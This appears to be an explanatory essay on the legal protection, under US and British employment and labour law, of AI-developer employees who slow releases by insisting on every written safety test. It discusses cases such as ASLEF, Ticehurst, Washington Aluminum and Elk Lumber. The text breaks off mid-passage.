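# Protection from retaliation for employees of AI developers who slow work by insisting on safety rules

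## Working to rule, at-will employment and safety checks at AI developers

Working to rule means doing exactly what the rules and the contract require, and no more, so that work slows down. Employees who do this keep working and being paid, but they give up the favours and shortcuts that normally keep an organisation moving, and they carry out checks that everyone had got used to skipping. Postal workers, railway staff and customs officers have all done it. Employees of the companies that build the most capable AI systems could do it too. These companies have published rules for testing their systems before release, and some of their employees think development is moving too fast. An evaluator who insisted on every written test could delay a very expensive product.

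In the United States, whether the employer could lawfully fire that evaluator depends on which of several bodies of law applies. Labour law protects some of the action that employees take together. Courts have made exceptions to the employer's general freedom to dismiss. Federal and state whistleblower laws protect certain reports and, less often, certain refusals. Each of these protections has its own conditions, and an employee who meets none of them can usually be fired even for following safety rules.

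### Working to rule, strikes and slowdowns

Working to rule can mean doing only what the contract requires or following workplace rules strictly. British organisations, which use the term more than American ones do, tend to stress the contract. Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes in Great Britain, describes working to rule in *The law on industrial action* as refusing work that is optional under the contract, such as overtime. NHS Employers, in *Managing industrial action*, similarly refers to staff who do the minimum that their contract requires. *Action Short of Strike*, the union UNISON's instructions to health workers, also covers following rules, listing "working strictly to health and safety protocols" alongside taking every break and refusing unpaid hours.

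In one often-retold case, Austrian postal workers began weighing every item, as the rules required. They had normally accepted obviously light items without weighing them. By the second day, unweighed mail filled the office.

Employees who insist on thorough safety testing at an AI developer are more like the Austrian postal workers who weighed every parcel than like workers who refuse optional overtime. The postal workers did their assigned job more thoroughly than their employer wanted, rather than withholding extra work.

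A strike is easier to recognise than working to rule. NHS Employers defines a strike as "any concerted stoppage of work", and strikers normally go without pay while it lasts. In a slowdown, employees stay at work and are still paid, but deliberately produce less or work more slowly. For example, a packer might handle forty boxes an hour instead of sixty, without citing any rule. Working to rule can reduce output just as much, but the employee can point to a written rule. American usage often calls both a "slowdown", so the label employees choose for their action doesn't reliably show which it is.

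In a partial strike, employees refuse some duties or hours but continue to do, and be paid for, the rest. Refusing overtime may count as one if the extra hours are part of the job. Acas classes refusing overtime as working to rule, while NHS Employers lists an overtime ban separately and says that whether a ban breaches the contract depends on the contract's terms. It makes sense to treat overtime separately here too, because an evaluator can refuse to work on Saturday and still skip half the safety checks during the week.

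A whistleblower tells somebody, perhaps a manager, a regulator or a journalist, about wrongdoing or danger, and may go on working at full speed. Lawyers use the term "protected disclosure" for a report whose content and recipient bring it within a whistleblower law, which is narrower than the common use of "whistleblower" for any employee who raises a safety concern. An employee who runs a test slowly does not, by that alone, tell anyone about wrongdoing or danger.

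### At-will employment

Employment in the US is at will by default, meaning either side may end it at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered, includes this rule in its Labor Code. Montana is the only state to have replaced it, requiring employers to have good cause to fire someone after a probation period.

Under the at-will rule, an employer does not need to justify a dismissal. A manager may fire an evaluator for being slow, for being tiresome in meetings, because of a mistaken belief about who caused a delay, or for no reason at all. The employee has no general right to be told the reason or to be dismissed only for a good one. A few states give dismissed workers some right to an explanation. Missouri, for instance, lets some of them demand a letter stating the cause, but an employer can comply with a truthful letter that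 gives a poor reason.

Union contracts usually change this because most contain a "just cause" clause, which requires the employer to defend a dismissal before an arbitrator who can reinstate the employee. Research staff at the large US AI developers generally have no union contract. Some senior employees negotiate a definition of "cause", but these terms tend to govern severance pay and shares and still let the employer dismiss them.

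*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that competition for talent had pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, which gave them great leverage over their employers. That leverage may well deter a company from firing them, but it gives them no grounds to sue if they are fired, and it does little to protect an evaluator whom the company can replace.

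For everyone else, protection depends on which reasons for firing the law forbids. Race and sex are familiar examples. The National Labor Relations Act (NLRA), which governs most private employers and which the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces, adds a less familiar one. The NLRB's *NLRA and the Right to Strike* cites a 1962 Supreme Court case about workers who walked out because their workplace was too cold. They had no union, but the employer still could not lawfully fire them for walking out. An at-will employee without a union can therefore have legal protection if a law covers the conduct.

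### The four parts of a retaliation claim

Retaliation means dismissal or other harm imposed on an employee because of an act the law protects. The details differ from one law to another, but most claims have the same four parts:

1. The employee did something that a particular law protects.
2. The employer knew about it or, under some laws, suspected it.
3. The employee suffered a harm, such as dismissal, demotion or a pay cut.
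4. The protected act caused the harm, at least in part.

For someone working to rule, the hardest part of a retaliation claim is often showing that they did something the law protects. The law has no general category of "acting responsibly", so the conduct has to fit a recognised class, such as a protected disclosure, concerted activity or a protected refusal. Concerted activity is action by employees together, or by one on behalf of others, and US labour law may protect it with or without a union. A protected refusal is a refusal to carry out an order that the employer may not lawfully punish, usually because obeying would break a law or cause serious danger. The same conduct may fit several of these classes or none.

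Proving that the employer knew about the protest can be difficult when the protest is quiet. A manager who sees only a late report may not know that a safety concern caused the delay. An email from the employee explaining why the tests are taking longer may establish the employer's knowledge, but it may also establish that the employee slowed the work on purpose.

The parties rarely dispute that a dismissal harmed the employee, who at an AI developer can lose unvested shares as well as salary.

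Employers and employees usually disagree about the causal link. The employer offers another reason, perhaps poor performance or a breach of confidentiality, as OpenAI did on 1 October 2026 when it fired three employees for what it described as mishandling sensitive information, according to Curi. In a working-to-rule case, the competing explanations may even concern the same event. For example, the company may say it fired an evaluator because a report was late, while the evaluator says the report was late because they ran all the tests. Laws differ in how strong the link must be, so an employee with the same evidence may win under one law and lose under another.

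### How a safety framework can delay a release

A safety framework is a developer's published document that sets out the tests and safeguards a model needs before the developer trains it further, uses it or releases it. Delay is part of the design, because a check that could never delay any of these steps would be of little use.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example because several people must act before a model is released. It covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. Every leading model that OpenAI plans to release first goes through automated tests. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group may conclude that the model has stayed below the danger thresholds or that it has crossed one.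 If it wants more evidence, it may recommend a "deep dive", which can involve experts attacking the model, outside evaluators or laboratory studies.

OpenAI's process adds steps as the apparent danger rises. A model that reaches the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff then also prepare a Safeguards Report on the protections they plan. The advisory group reviews the report and can recommend release, ask for further evaluation of the safeguards, or find them inadequate. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

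The advisory group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The evaluators who run the tests have no veto, but the advisory group needs a report to review, and the people who write it have some control over when it is finished and what it leaves out.

Safety requirements slow work at OpenAI. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models OpenAI intended to release. The company's largest planned run of that kind was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting for more secure computing environments. OpenAI also described a rule that leaves the decision to stop to staff. When the monitoring system raises an alert of the highest priority, OpenAI calls in its safety, security and research teams and expects them to pause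 the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A team member who followed this rule to the letter could halt costly work while doing exactly what the company asked. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time, because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws.

Anthropic's arrangements give an individual tester less to rely on. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves the relevant decisions about developing and deploying models. The company publishes its main Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each release, though it promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises to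 protect them from retaliation. OpenAI also invites employees to report breaches of its framework. Courts may or may not enforce such promises by an employer.

Both documents leave a great deal to judgement. The Austrian postal workers had a specific rule to follow, which was to weigh everything, but an AI evaluator may have only a general duty to assess all the available evidence. Two competent people can disagree about how many repeat runs that takes. Working to rule is therefore easiest where a developer has turned its published framework into detailed internal procedures with named tests and a timetable.

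It also assumes that normal practice is quicker than the written process. There is some sign of this in the industry. *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, an article in The Decoder, mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. A shorter review need not break any rule if better tools account for the time saved.

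OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document, commits the company not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards bring that risk down. OpenAI wrote it partly to meet a California statute that now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

### No known work-to-rule up to October 2026

As of early October 2026, there was no known report of employees at an AI developer working to rule together. Curi, who wrote about staff dissent at the leading developers at that time, mentioned none. People worried about AI risk have proposed a union of AI workers that could coordinate slowdowns across several companies.

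Employees have protested in other ways. Curi described open letters, public criticism of company strategy, and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, whose safety complaints several remaining colleagues then endorsed. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that signatories of the best-known letter, from July 2026, asked the US government to help develop the means of slowing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, so it is an unusual example of protest against an employer. The pauses at OpenAI in August were management decisions.

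Working to rule is harder to notice than a strike, so the lack of reports is weaker evidence that it hasn't happened. If five people stop skipping tests, there is no picket line to see, and their manager may attribute the delay to a difficult model.

### An invented example

Suppose that a developer's safety framework allows ten working days for the tests before a release. Five evaluators in San Francisco, none of them in a union, run those tests. They usually finish in four days, because they work weekends and skip the repeat runs that would show whether a result holds up. Four things might then happen, each independent of the others:

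- Case A: One evaluator refuses an order to sign an incomplete test report.
- Case B: All five agree to use the full ten days in order to delay the release.
- Case C: All five agree to stop weekend work.
- Case D: One evaluator sends the draft report to an outside safety group.

In every case the developer fires those who took part.

The evaluators in Case B never exceed the time that the framework allows, but they have agreed that delay is the aim, so "working to rule" and "slowdown" both fairly describe what they do. In Case C the evaluators withdraw hours, and nothing suggests that they test differently during the week. The evaluator in Case A acts alone and refuses to sign, but may have worked as fast as anyone. In Case D the pace of work does not change, but a draft document goes to people outside the company who are neither the evaluator's managers nor a public authority.

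## Britain: following the rules as a breach of contract, and the protections that remain

Employees in Britain can breach their employment contracts by doing exactly what their employer's rules require. In 1972, three English judges held that railway staff had done so by working to rule. British courts still use the judges' reasoning, which depends on how employees read the rules and why they have started to follow them so closely. An AI developer could raise the same questions about an evaluator who suddenly begins to run every written test.

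### The railway work-to-rule of 1972

In *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)*, the Court of Appeal had to decide whether railway staff were breaking their contracts by following their unions' instructions to work to rule and to refuse overtime, Sunday work and work on rest days. The question mattered because a statute of the time let the government ask a court to order a ballot of the workforce, but for action short of a strike it could do so only if the staff were breaking their contracts. The case did not concern a dismissal.

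Following the rules could be a breach of contract partly because drivers followed only some of them. They took some rules very literally, such as the one telling them to satisfy themselves that the engine was in order, but ignored another, which told staff to make every effort to keep trains moving and prevent avoidable delay. The rules were also not contract terms in themselves. Brightmine's *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)* (1972) summarises the decision as holding that they were guides to doing the work, and that staff had to read them reasonably.

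Lord Denning gave two reasons for finding a breach. First, staff should read the rules together and in the light of how the railway normally applied them, so a driver who took far too long over an engine check was acting on a misreading of the rule. Second, employees who set out together to disrupt the business broke their contracts, even by acts that would otherwise have been lawful. Denning accepted that an employee who acted in good faith could say "I am only obeying the rule book".

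Lord Justice Buckley reasoned that because the railway employed people to run a commercial service, each contract contained an unwritten term that the employee would serve the employer faithfully and not deliberately defeat that commercial purpose. On this view, drivers could breach their contracts even while following every rule to the letter. But Buckley added that the employer could not use this term to demand extra hours or to require employees "to work an unsafe system of work".

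Lord Justice Roskill was more cautious about goodwill. He accepted that, in theory, an employee can perform a contract properly without any goodwill towards the employer, and can break one despite the best intentions. He doubted that the distinction was so clear in practice, because people who work grudgingly may easily break an express or unwritten term. He thought employees must not obey instructions in a wholly unreasonable way that disrupted the system they were employed to run.

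The court separately held that staff had no duty to work on Sundays or rest days, so they could refuse even if they meant to be obstructive. But they had a limited duty to work a nine-hour shift when the roster required it, and refusing the ninth hour was a breach.

### Managers who withdraw goodwill

The Court of Appeal extended this reasoning in *British Telecommunications v Ticehurst* (1992). Ticehurst was a manager at BT whose union had called for a "withdrawal of goodwill" during a dispute. BT asked her to sign an undertaking to work normally. She refused, and BT sent her home without pay until the dispute ended. She sued for her wages and lost.

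Lord Justice Ralph Gibson held that a manager who supervises others and has to use judgement owes the employer faithful service. A manager who is free to do a task in either of two ways breaks the contract by choosing one to cause disruption rather than in an honest exercise of discretion. Because Ticehurst intended to go on withholding goodwill, BT could decline the partial service she offered and pay her nothing, without waiting for damage to occur.

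An employer can withhold all pay even when an employee refuses only a small part of the job. In 1989 the Court of Appeal heard the case of a Tower Hamlets housing officer who, on his union's instructions, did all his work except answering councillors' enquiries. Old Square Chambers' *Wliuszynski v London Borough of Tower Hamlets* records his argument that he had substantially performed his contract and that the council had taken the benefit of his work. The court held that the council could withhold all his pay for the period because he had announced that he would not carry out a material part of his duties.

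### What intent adds to an otherwise permitted act

Why someone performed a contract does not usually matter in law. A builder who finishes a wall on time purely to annoy a rival has still performed the contract. Denning's second argument is an exception, and a later case narrowed it.

In *Burgess v Stevedoring Services* (2002), the Privy Council in London, which hears appeals from Bermuda, held that dockworkers there had not broken their contracts by refusing voluntary overtime. An employee may break a contract by working disruptively while claiming to perform it, but not by declining something it never required, whatever the motive. The ruling mattered to unions, according to Thompsons in *Burgess and others v Stevedoring Services Limited* (2002), because Denning's test treated a work-to-rule as a breach, so they had to go through the burdensome balloting procedure before calling one.

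Intent therefore matters mainly where the contract leaves the employee a choice. Suppose a written procedure allows one to three runs of a test. Two evaluators each do three, one to check whether the result holds up and the other to make the company miss its release date. Under *Ticehurst*, only the second has broken the contract. Their test records would look identical, so the employer would need other evidence of purpose, such as messages among colleagues.

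If the procedure requires exactly three runs, it is harder to see how the evaluator's intent could matter. The evaluator has no discretion to abuse, and an employer that would be content with two runs can rewrite the procedure. In his first argument, though, Denning read the rules in light of normal practice, so if everyone had skipped the third run for a year, the employer could reply that two runs had become the reasonable reading. This part of the judgment is the least convincing when applied to safety checks, because regularly skipping part of a check would then change what the check requires.

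Buckley's reasoning is also less favourable to an AI developer than to a railway. A developer employs evaluators partly to find out whether a model is safe to release, and its safety framework allows for the possibility that the answer will cause delay. Thorough testing serves that purpose. Evaluators would find this harder to argue if they had agreed among themselves that they wanted the delay whatever the tests showed.

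### Unfair dismissal and industrial action

In Britain, a dismissal can be unfair even if the employee broke the contract. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, the employer must show a potentially fair reason, such as misconduct or poor performance. An employment tribunal then decides whether the employer acted reasonably in treating that reason as enough to dismiss the employee. An employer that gives no warning and holds no hearing will often lose, even if it had grounds for complaint.

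In early December 2026 an employee generally needs two years' service to bring this claim. Under the government's timetable, reproduced in Caithness Business' *Plan to Make Work Pay and Employment Rights Act*, the period falls to six months for dismissals from 1 January 2027, and the cap on compensation is removed. According to Taylor Wessing's *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), the change applies to people already in their jobs. Someone hired in June 2026 would have no ordinary claim if fired on 31 December, but would have one if fired the next day.

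Employees taking part in industrial action have weaker protection. If the employer fires everyone taking part at the time and rehires none of them within three months, a tribunal generally cannot consider whether the dismissals were fair. It can if the employer fires only some of them. Union members whose union has not authorised the action usually have no claim in either situation. These restrictions can apply even if the employees have not breached their contracts. In *Power Packing Casemakers Ltd. v. Faust and Others* (1983), reported by ICLR, the Court of Appeal held that employees who refused overtime their contracts did not require were still taking industrial action, because they were putting pressure on the employer.

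A work-to-rule is protected, even though it may breach the contract, if it follows a lawful union ballot in which members vote separately on a strike and on action short of a strike. The protection against dismissal normally lasted 12 weeks until the Employment Rights Act 2025 removed that limit on 18 February 2026. Acas now describes dismissal for taking part as automatically unfair. The employer may still withhold pay. According to Burges Salmon's *ERA reforms in depth industrial action*, the union must give the employer ten days' notice, and its mandate now lasts 12 months.

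The union also needs a "trade dispute" with the employer. XpertHR's *Industrial action* describes a 1983 case in which a telecommunications engineers' union failed this test. The law required the dispute to relate wholly or mainly to listed employment matters, such as pay, duties or dismissals. The Court of Appeal concluded that the union was probably acting on political objections to government policy, not fears of redundancy.

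A union worried about the public risks of an AI model could fail for the same reason. In *British Broadcasting Corporation v Hearn* (1977), broadcasting staff threatened to block the satellite broadcast of the Cup Final to South Africa in protest at apartheid. Denning held that this was not yet a trade dispute, but said it could have become one if the staff had first asked for a term in their contracts excusing them from such broadcasts. Evaluators who demand a contractual right to finish every required test would therefore have a stronger case than those who demand that the company abandon a model. A judge might still examine whether the demand reflected the real grievance. In 1982 one of the Law Lords warned that a union could not turn an unrelated grievance into a trade dispute merely by asking for a new contract term.

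Until recently, strikers had protection against dismissal but not against other punishments by their employers. Fiona Mercer, a support worker and workplace union representative, took part in a lawful strike, and her employer suspended her. In *Secretary of State for Business and Trade v Mercer* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the existing statute did not protect her from this (Ashwood and Rosney, *ERA 2025*, 2026). The court could not interpret the statute in a way that closed the gap, so it declared the law incompatible with Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of association. Such a declaration puts pressure on Parliament but does not change the law.

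Parliament responded in the 2025 Act with a right not to suffer "detriment of a prescribed description", leaving ministers to define the forbidden harms in regulations. The right applies only if the employer's sole or main purpose is to deter or punish protected industrial action (UK Labour Law Blog, 2026). That purpose could be hard to prove if a company moves an evaluator to another team and cites the project's needs. A&O Shearman's *UK industrial action reform* gave 30 October 2026 as the start date.

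International labour standards protect people who work to rule more than British law does. The International Labour Organization's Committee on Freedom of Association, which hears complaints against governments, counts working to rule and go-slows as forms of strike action. It accepts restrictions on such action only if it stops being peaceful. The organisation's committee of legal experts takes a similar view, but employers' representatives at the organisation have disputed that the relevant convention protects strikes at all. A dismissed evaluator could not win in a British tribunal simply by citing these committees.

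### Reporting danger and refusing to add to it

British whistleblower law protects workers from their first day and does not cap compensation. To be protected, a disclosure must convey information, and the worker must reasonably believe that making it is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of several listed kinds of wrongdoing or danger. The list includes crimes, breaches of legal duties, and danger to somebody's health or safety, where it "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the list in April 2026, according to Penningtons' *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), but nothing specific to AI.

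An evaluator can therefore report a dangerous model without identifying a law that the company has broken. But the word "likely" may cause difficulty, because the Employment Appeal Tribunal has read it, in relation to legal breaches, to mean probable rather than possible. An evaluator who thinks a model has a one per cent chance of helping someone to make a weapon might have to argue that exposure to such a risk is itself a danger. A test result showing that a safeguard fails would be much stronger evidence than a general worry.

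Telling a manager is usually enough to qualify for protection. Disclosures to an officially listed regulator must meet a somewhat higher standard. The standard is higher still for disclosures to journalists or campaign groups, where the worker must normally have raised the matter before or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up.

The law protects the disclosure but not everything the employee does to support it. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a teacher who believed that his school's new computer network was insecure broke into it to prove the point, and the school disciplined him. The Court of Appeal held that the school had punished him for the break-in and not for his warning. An AI developer could similarly argue that it fired an evaluator for working slowly and not for the email explaining the danger.

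British law also protects some refusals to work. An employer may not fire an employee for taking appropriate steps to protect themselves or "other persons" from a danger that the employee reasonably believes to be serious and imminent. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef refused to cook chicken that he thought unfit to eat. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "other persons" could include members of the public. An evaluator who refuses to approve a model hours before its release might cite this case, although the danger from unsafe chicken is easier to show and much more immediate.

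In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It forbids retaliation. Once an employee shows that they made a report and suffered harm, the employer must prove that the harm had another cause. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so skipping a necessary evaluation could be a breach that an employee may report. The directive does not give employees a general right to slow down or refuse work. A researcher in London could send information to the EU's AI Office but, because Britain has left the EU, could not rely on the directive in a British tribunal. A colleague in Paris could rely on the French law that implements it.

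### Google DeepMind in London

Google DeepMind publishes a safety framework, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and many of its researchers work in London. An evaluator there might find that a team plans to release a model without a test that the framework requires. The evaluator's safest first step would be to tell a manager in writing which test is missing and what danger it was meant to detect. That could be a protected disclosure even on the evaluator's first day of work. If the evaluator then takes the full time allowed for the test to get a reliable answer, even Denning's account of good faith would favour them.

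Confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses do not remove this protection, because British law makes a contract term void so far as it prevents a protected disclosure. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that DeepMind staff were this autumn challenging a lifelong ban on disparaging the company, which they feared could stop warnings about AI risks. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned over the company's military work, had publicised the clause. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, credits her with helping to force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff. Employees who don't know that a clause is void may still stay quiet because of it.

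DeepMind's London staff may soon have a recognised union. In May 2026, Communication Workers Union (CWU) members there voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The company refused to grant recognition voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas. If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can impose recognition (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026). On 1 December, Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reported that a vote covering about 1,200 employees was expected soon. Another union, Prospect, has gained permission to recruit in Google's British offices under a new legal right of access (Stan, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, 2026).

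The campaign grew mainly out of objections to military uses of the company's technology. Its supporters want an independent ethics body and a right to refuse certain projects on moral grounds. Those demands resemble the contract term that Denning suggested in *Hearn*, and a similar right could let an evaluator refuse to skip safety checks. According to the union supporters who spoke to Steinhorn, the company says it need only negotiate over matters such as hours and holidays. The statute largely supports this position, because imposed recognition covers pay, hours and holidays unless the parties agree to more. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, which the other union in the joint campaign circulated, asked for bargaining on exactly those three subjects.

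A union can organise a protected work-to-rule at a company that does not recognise it, provided that it has a trade dispute, ballots its members and follows the required procedure. Recognition would give the union a regular forum for negotiating over working hours, including the weekend work that makes a quick release possible.

### Cases A and B in London

In Case A, one evaluator refuses an order to sign an incomplete test report. If the evaluator has worked for the company long enough, the company would have to show a tribunal why it fired them, and it would presumably describe the refusal as misconduct. The tribunal would then ask whether the order was reasonable. The company would find it hard to defend an order to certify a report as complete when both sides knew it wasn't, so the evaluator would have a good chance of winning.

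An evaluator who hasn't worked there long enough to claim ordinary unfair dismissal would need one of the protections that apply from the first day. It would help if the evaluator had told the manager in writing what was missing and whom it might endanger, but the evaluator would have to prove that this disclosure, rather than the refusal to sign, was the main reason for the dismissal.

In Case B, all five evaluators use the full ten days because they have agreed to delay the release. They could argue that the framework gave them the time, but Denning's reasoning and *Ticehurst* would support the company because they chose the slower course in order to disrupt. They have no union and have held no ballot, so their action is not protected. If the company fires all five while they are still taking part and rehires none within three months, a tribunal generally cannot consider whether the dismissals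 were fair. If it keeps one because only she can operate the test equipment, the other four can bring ordinary unfair dismissal claims, provided they have enough service.

At-will employment makes the larger difference in Case A. In San Francisco, the evaluator must find a law that forbids the firing, while a long-serving evaluator in London can require the company to justify it. The five in Case B could lose their jobs without a remedy even in London, and US labour law also gives little protection to employees who deliberately slow work.

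## Slowdowns under US labour law, including those carried out in the name of safety

US labour law protects employees who walk out together more reliably than employees who stay at work and slow down. The five evaluators in Case B, who agree to use the full ten days to delay a release, might be better protected if they all walked out instead. This follows from how the NLRB and the courts have read Section 7 of the NLRA, though it seems perverse when the work is safety testing.

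Section 7 of the NLRA gives employees the right to form unions, to bargain collectively and to engage in "other concerted activities" for bargaining or for "other mutual aid or protection". If an employer fires someone for using these rights, the NLRB (the Board) can order reinstatement with back pay. Whether the NLRA covers AI researchers, and whether worries about AI safety count as mutual aid or protection, are separate questions. This section assumes for now that the answer to both is yes.

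### The right to walk out

The 1962 Supreme Court case about the cold workplace shows how little employees have to do to gain this protection. On 5 January 1959 the temperature in Baltimore fell to 11°F (−12°C), and the furnace that heated Washington Aluminum's machine shop had broken down overnight. The foreman remarked that if the men had any guts they would go home, and seven of the eight machinists on the day shift did. At nine o'clock the company's president ordered them fired, citing a plant rule against leaving without the foreman's permission.

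In *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co* (1962), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the company had broken the law by firing machinists who walked out of a cold shop without permission. The machinists had made no specific demand, but they had complained about the cold before and hoped that leaving together would get the shop heated. The walkout may have been unnecessary, since the company was already trying to repair the furnace, but the Court considered this irrelevant because Section 7 does not require employees to act reasonably. The Court also held that the plant's rule against leaving without permission did not separately justify the dismissals, since such a rule would let a company forbid any stoppage by withholding permission. Section 7 does not protect action that is unlawful, violent or in breach of contract, or disloyalty that the Court considers "indefensible".

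According to NLRB guidance, an employer may not fire employees for a protected strike over better conditions, but it may replace them. Replaced strikers are still legally employees, but they usually have to wait for a vacancy before returning to work. Employees who strike over an employer's unfair labour practice have a stronger right to return, even if the employer must dismiss their replacements.

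### Lawful acts that can still cost a job

An act may be lawful even though Section 7 does not protect it. Employees who agree to work slowly do not usually break any law, but without Section 7 protection, the at-will rule applies to them unless another law protects them. The NLRB drew this distinction in *Walmart Stores, Inc* (2019), where it called certain repeated strikes "not unlawful" but allowed the employer to punish the strikers.

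A slowdown can also lead to an injunction, a court order to stop doing something. A judge can punish people who disobey it. Since 1932 the Norris-La Guardia Act has sharply limited the power of federal courts to issue injunctions in labour disputes, so a company governed by the NLRA will usually respond to a slowdown by disciplining employees. Airlines and railways can obtain injunctions much more easily, because the Railway Labor Act, the separate labour statute for those industries, imposes long periods during which economic pressure is forbidden.

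### Staying at work and doing less

The leading decision on slowdowns concerned workers who loaded timber for the Elk Lumber Company. The company had replaced a piece rate, under which they earned about $2.70 an hour, with a flat wage of $1.50 an hour. Each crew's output then fell from an average of one and a half carloads a day to one. The loaders, who had no recognised union, said one carload matched the quota at other plants in the area and they would load more for more money. The company said it was dissatisfied and promised to look into what another mill did, but it never reported back or told them how much it wanted them to load. It then fired them without warning.

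In 1950 the Board upheld the dismissals. It defined a slowdown as a pace that employees consciously choose, that the employer finds unsatisfactory, and that is slower than they could work or would work for more money. On this reasoning, employees who object to an employer's terms may stop work, but they may not stay and do only as much of the job as they think the pay deserves.

*The Slow-Down, an Unprotected Concerted Activity*, an unsigned 1951 note in the Yale Law Journal, criticised the definition as too broad. The loaders had not disobeyed any order, and the company's dissatisfaction showed only that it wanted more output. The note argued that the Board should at least have asked what output was normal, using past performance or similar plants as a guide. Two years earlier, a state labour board had rejected that test when it ordered a union at a steel company to end a slowdown that had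 cut output from 127% of the normal rate to between 100% and 105%.

The note also pointed out that Congress, in the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which amended the NLRA, had defined a strike to include "any concerted slowdown or other concerted interruption of operations by employees". Because the NLRA expressly preserves the right to strike, the two provisions together seem to protect slowdowns. The Board did not mention the definition in *Elk Lumber*, and the argument has not displaced the rule from that case. The definition can still hurt employees where the statute restricts strikes, because a slowdown may count as one.

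In *National Labor Relations Board v. Mac Smith Garment Company, Inc* (1955), the Fifth Circuit cited *Elk Lumber* for the principle that employees can lose their protection by using improper means, even if their objective is lawful. Evaluators who slow down to protect the public can therefore lose protection just as loaders who slow down for a higher wage can.

The Board's rulings on refusing overtime are less uniform. In *Valley City Furniture* (1954), the Board denied protection to employees who refused overtime, because they were trying to dictate their own terms while continuing to work. The same year, it ruled against transit workers in Honolulu whose union had planned to strike only at weekends. But in *Polytech* (1972), the Board presumed that a single joint refusal to work overtime is a protected strike. The employer can rebut that presumption by showing a plan or pattern of repeated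 refusals.

In *National Labor Relations Board v. Insurance Agents' International Union* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a union could bargain in good faith while its members used disruptive tactics at work to put pressure on their employer. During contract talks, Prudential's agents had refused for a time to seek new business. They also ignored reporting procedures, arrived late and spent "sit-in-mornings" at company offices without doing their usual tasks. Prudential accused the union of refusing to bargain in good faith, which the NLRA forbids. The Court rejected that claim and held that the Board had no authority to choose which economic weapons each side might use. It assumed, without deciding, that Section 7 did not protect the agents, so Prudential might still have been free to discipline them.

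The *Walmart* decision concerned employees who stopped work completely and then returned. In 2013, between 100 and 130 Walmart employees struck for five or six days to demonstrate at the annual shareholders' meeting, in the third of four strikes over pay and conditions. Walmart disciplined or fired 54 of them under its attendance policy. The Board held, by two votes to one, that this was lawful because the organisations behind the strikes had effectively admitted a plan to strike, return to work and strike again for the same goal. Even employees who had joined only that one strike lost protection. The majority added that employees may strike twice over the same demand if they decide on the second strike later.

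### Protest inside the workplace

Employees who stop work but stay on the premises do not automatically lose protection. In 2023 the Board applied a ten-factor test and found that the mattress maker Serta had unlawfully fired 13 workers who had stopped work. The test comes from a 2005 case about workers who refused to leave their employer's car park during a stoppage. OnLabor's *The NLRB Can Do Better When It Comes to Protecting Work Stoppages* argues that most of the factors should be irrelevant, which suggests that the result is hard for employees to predict.

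In *Vencare Ancillary Services, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2003), the Sixth Circuit treated a refusal to do part of a job as an unprotected partial strike. A group of therapists who objected to pay cuts and their workload told their manager that they would not see patients until somebody senior met them, but that they would stay in the building and do other work, such as paperwork. The Board sided with the therapists, but the court refused to enforce its order. The therapists would have had a much better case if they had refused all work that day.

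An on-the-job protest that does not stop or slow work can be legally protected. At Consolidated Communications, employees stood up and stretched together at an agreed time. *Breathe, Stretch, Strike* (2018) reports that the Board protected them because they had not refused work or slowed down. The company had no rule against stretching.

### Following the employer's own rules

A work-to-rule is harder to classify than the cut in output at Elk Lumber. In *Central Illinois Public Service Company* (1998), the NLRB avoided deciding whether Section 7 protects a work-to-rule.

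The company supplied gas and electricity. In 1993 its employees rejected its final contract offer but voted not to strike, after union officials warned that strikers might be permanently replaced. Instead, they began what the unions called an "inside game", refusing voluntary overtime, following every safety rule strictly, doing exactly what managers told them and no more, and arriving precisely on time. They also left their work trucks at company sites overnight, so they could not respond to emergencies after hours. After almost four weeks the company locked them out, barring them from work without pay. Its managers complained that employees had been getting "the best of both worlds" by pressuring the company while still collecting their wages.

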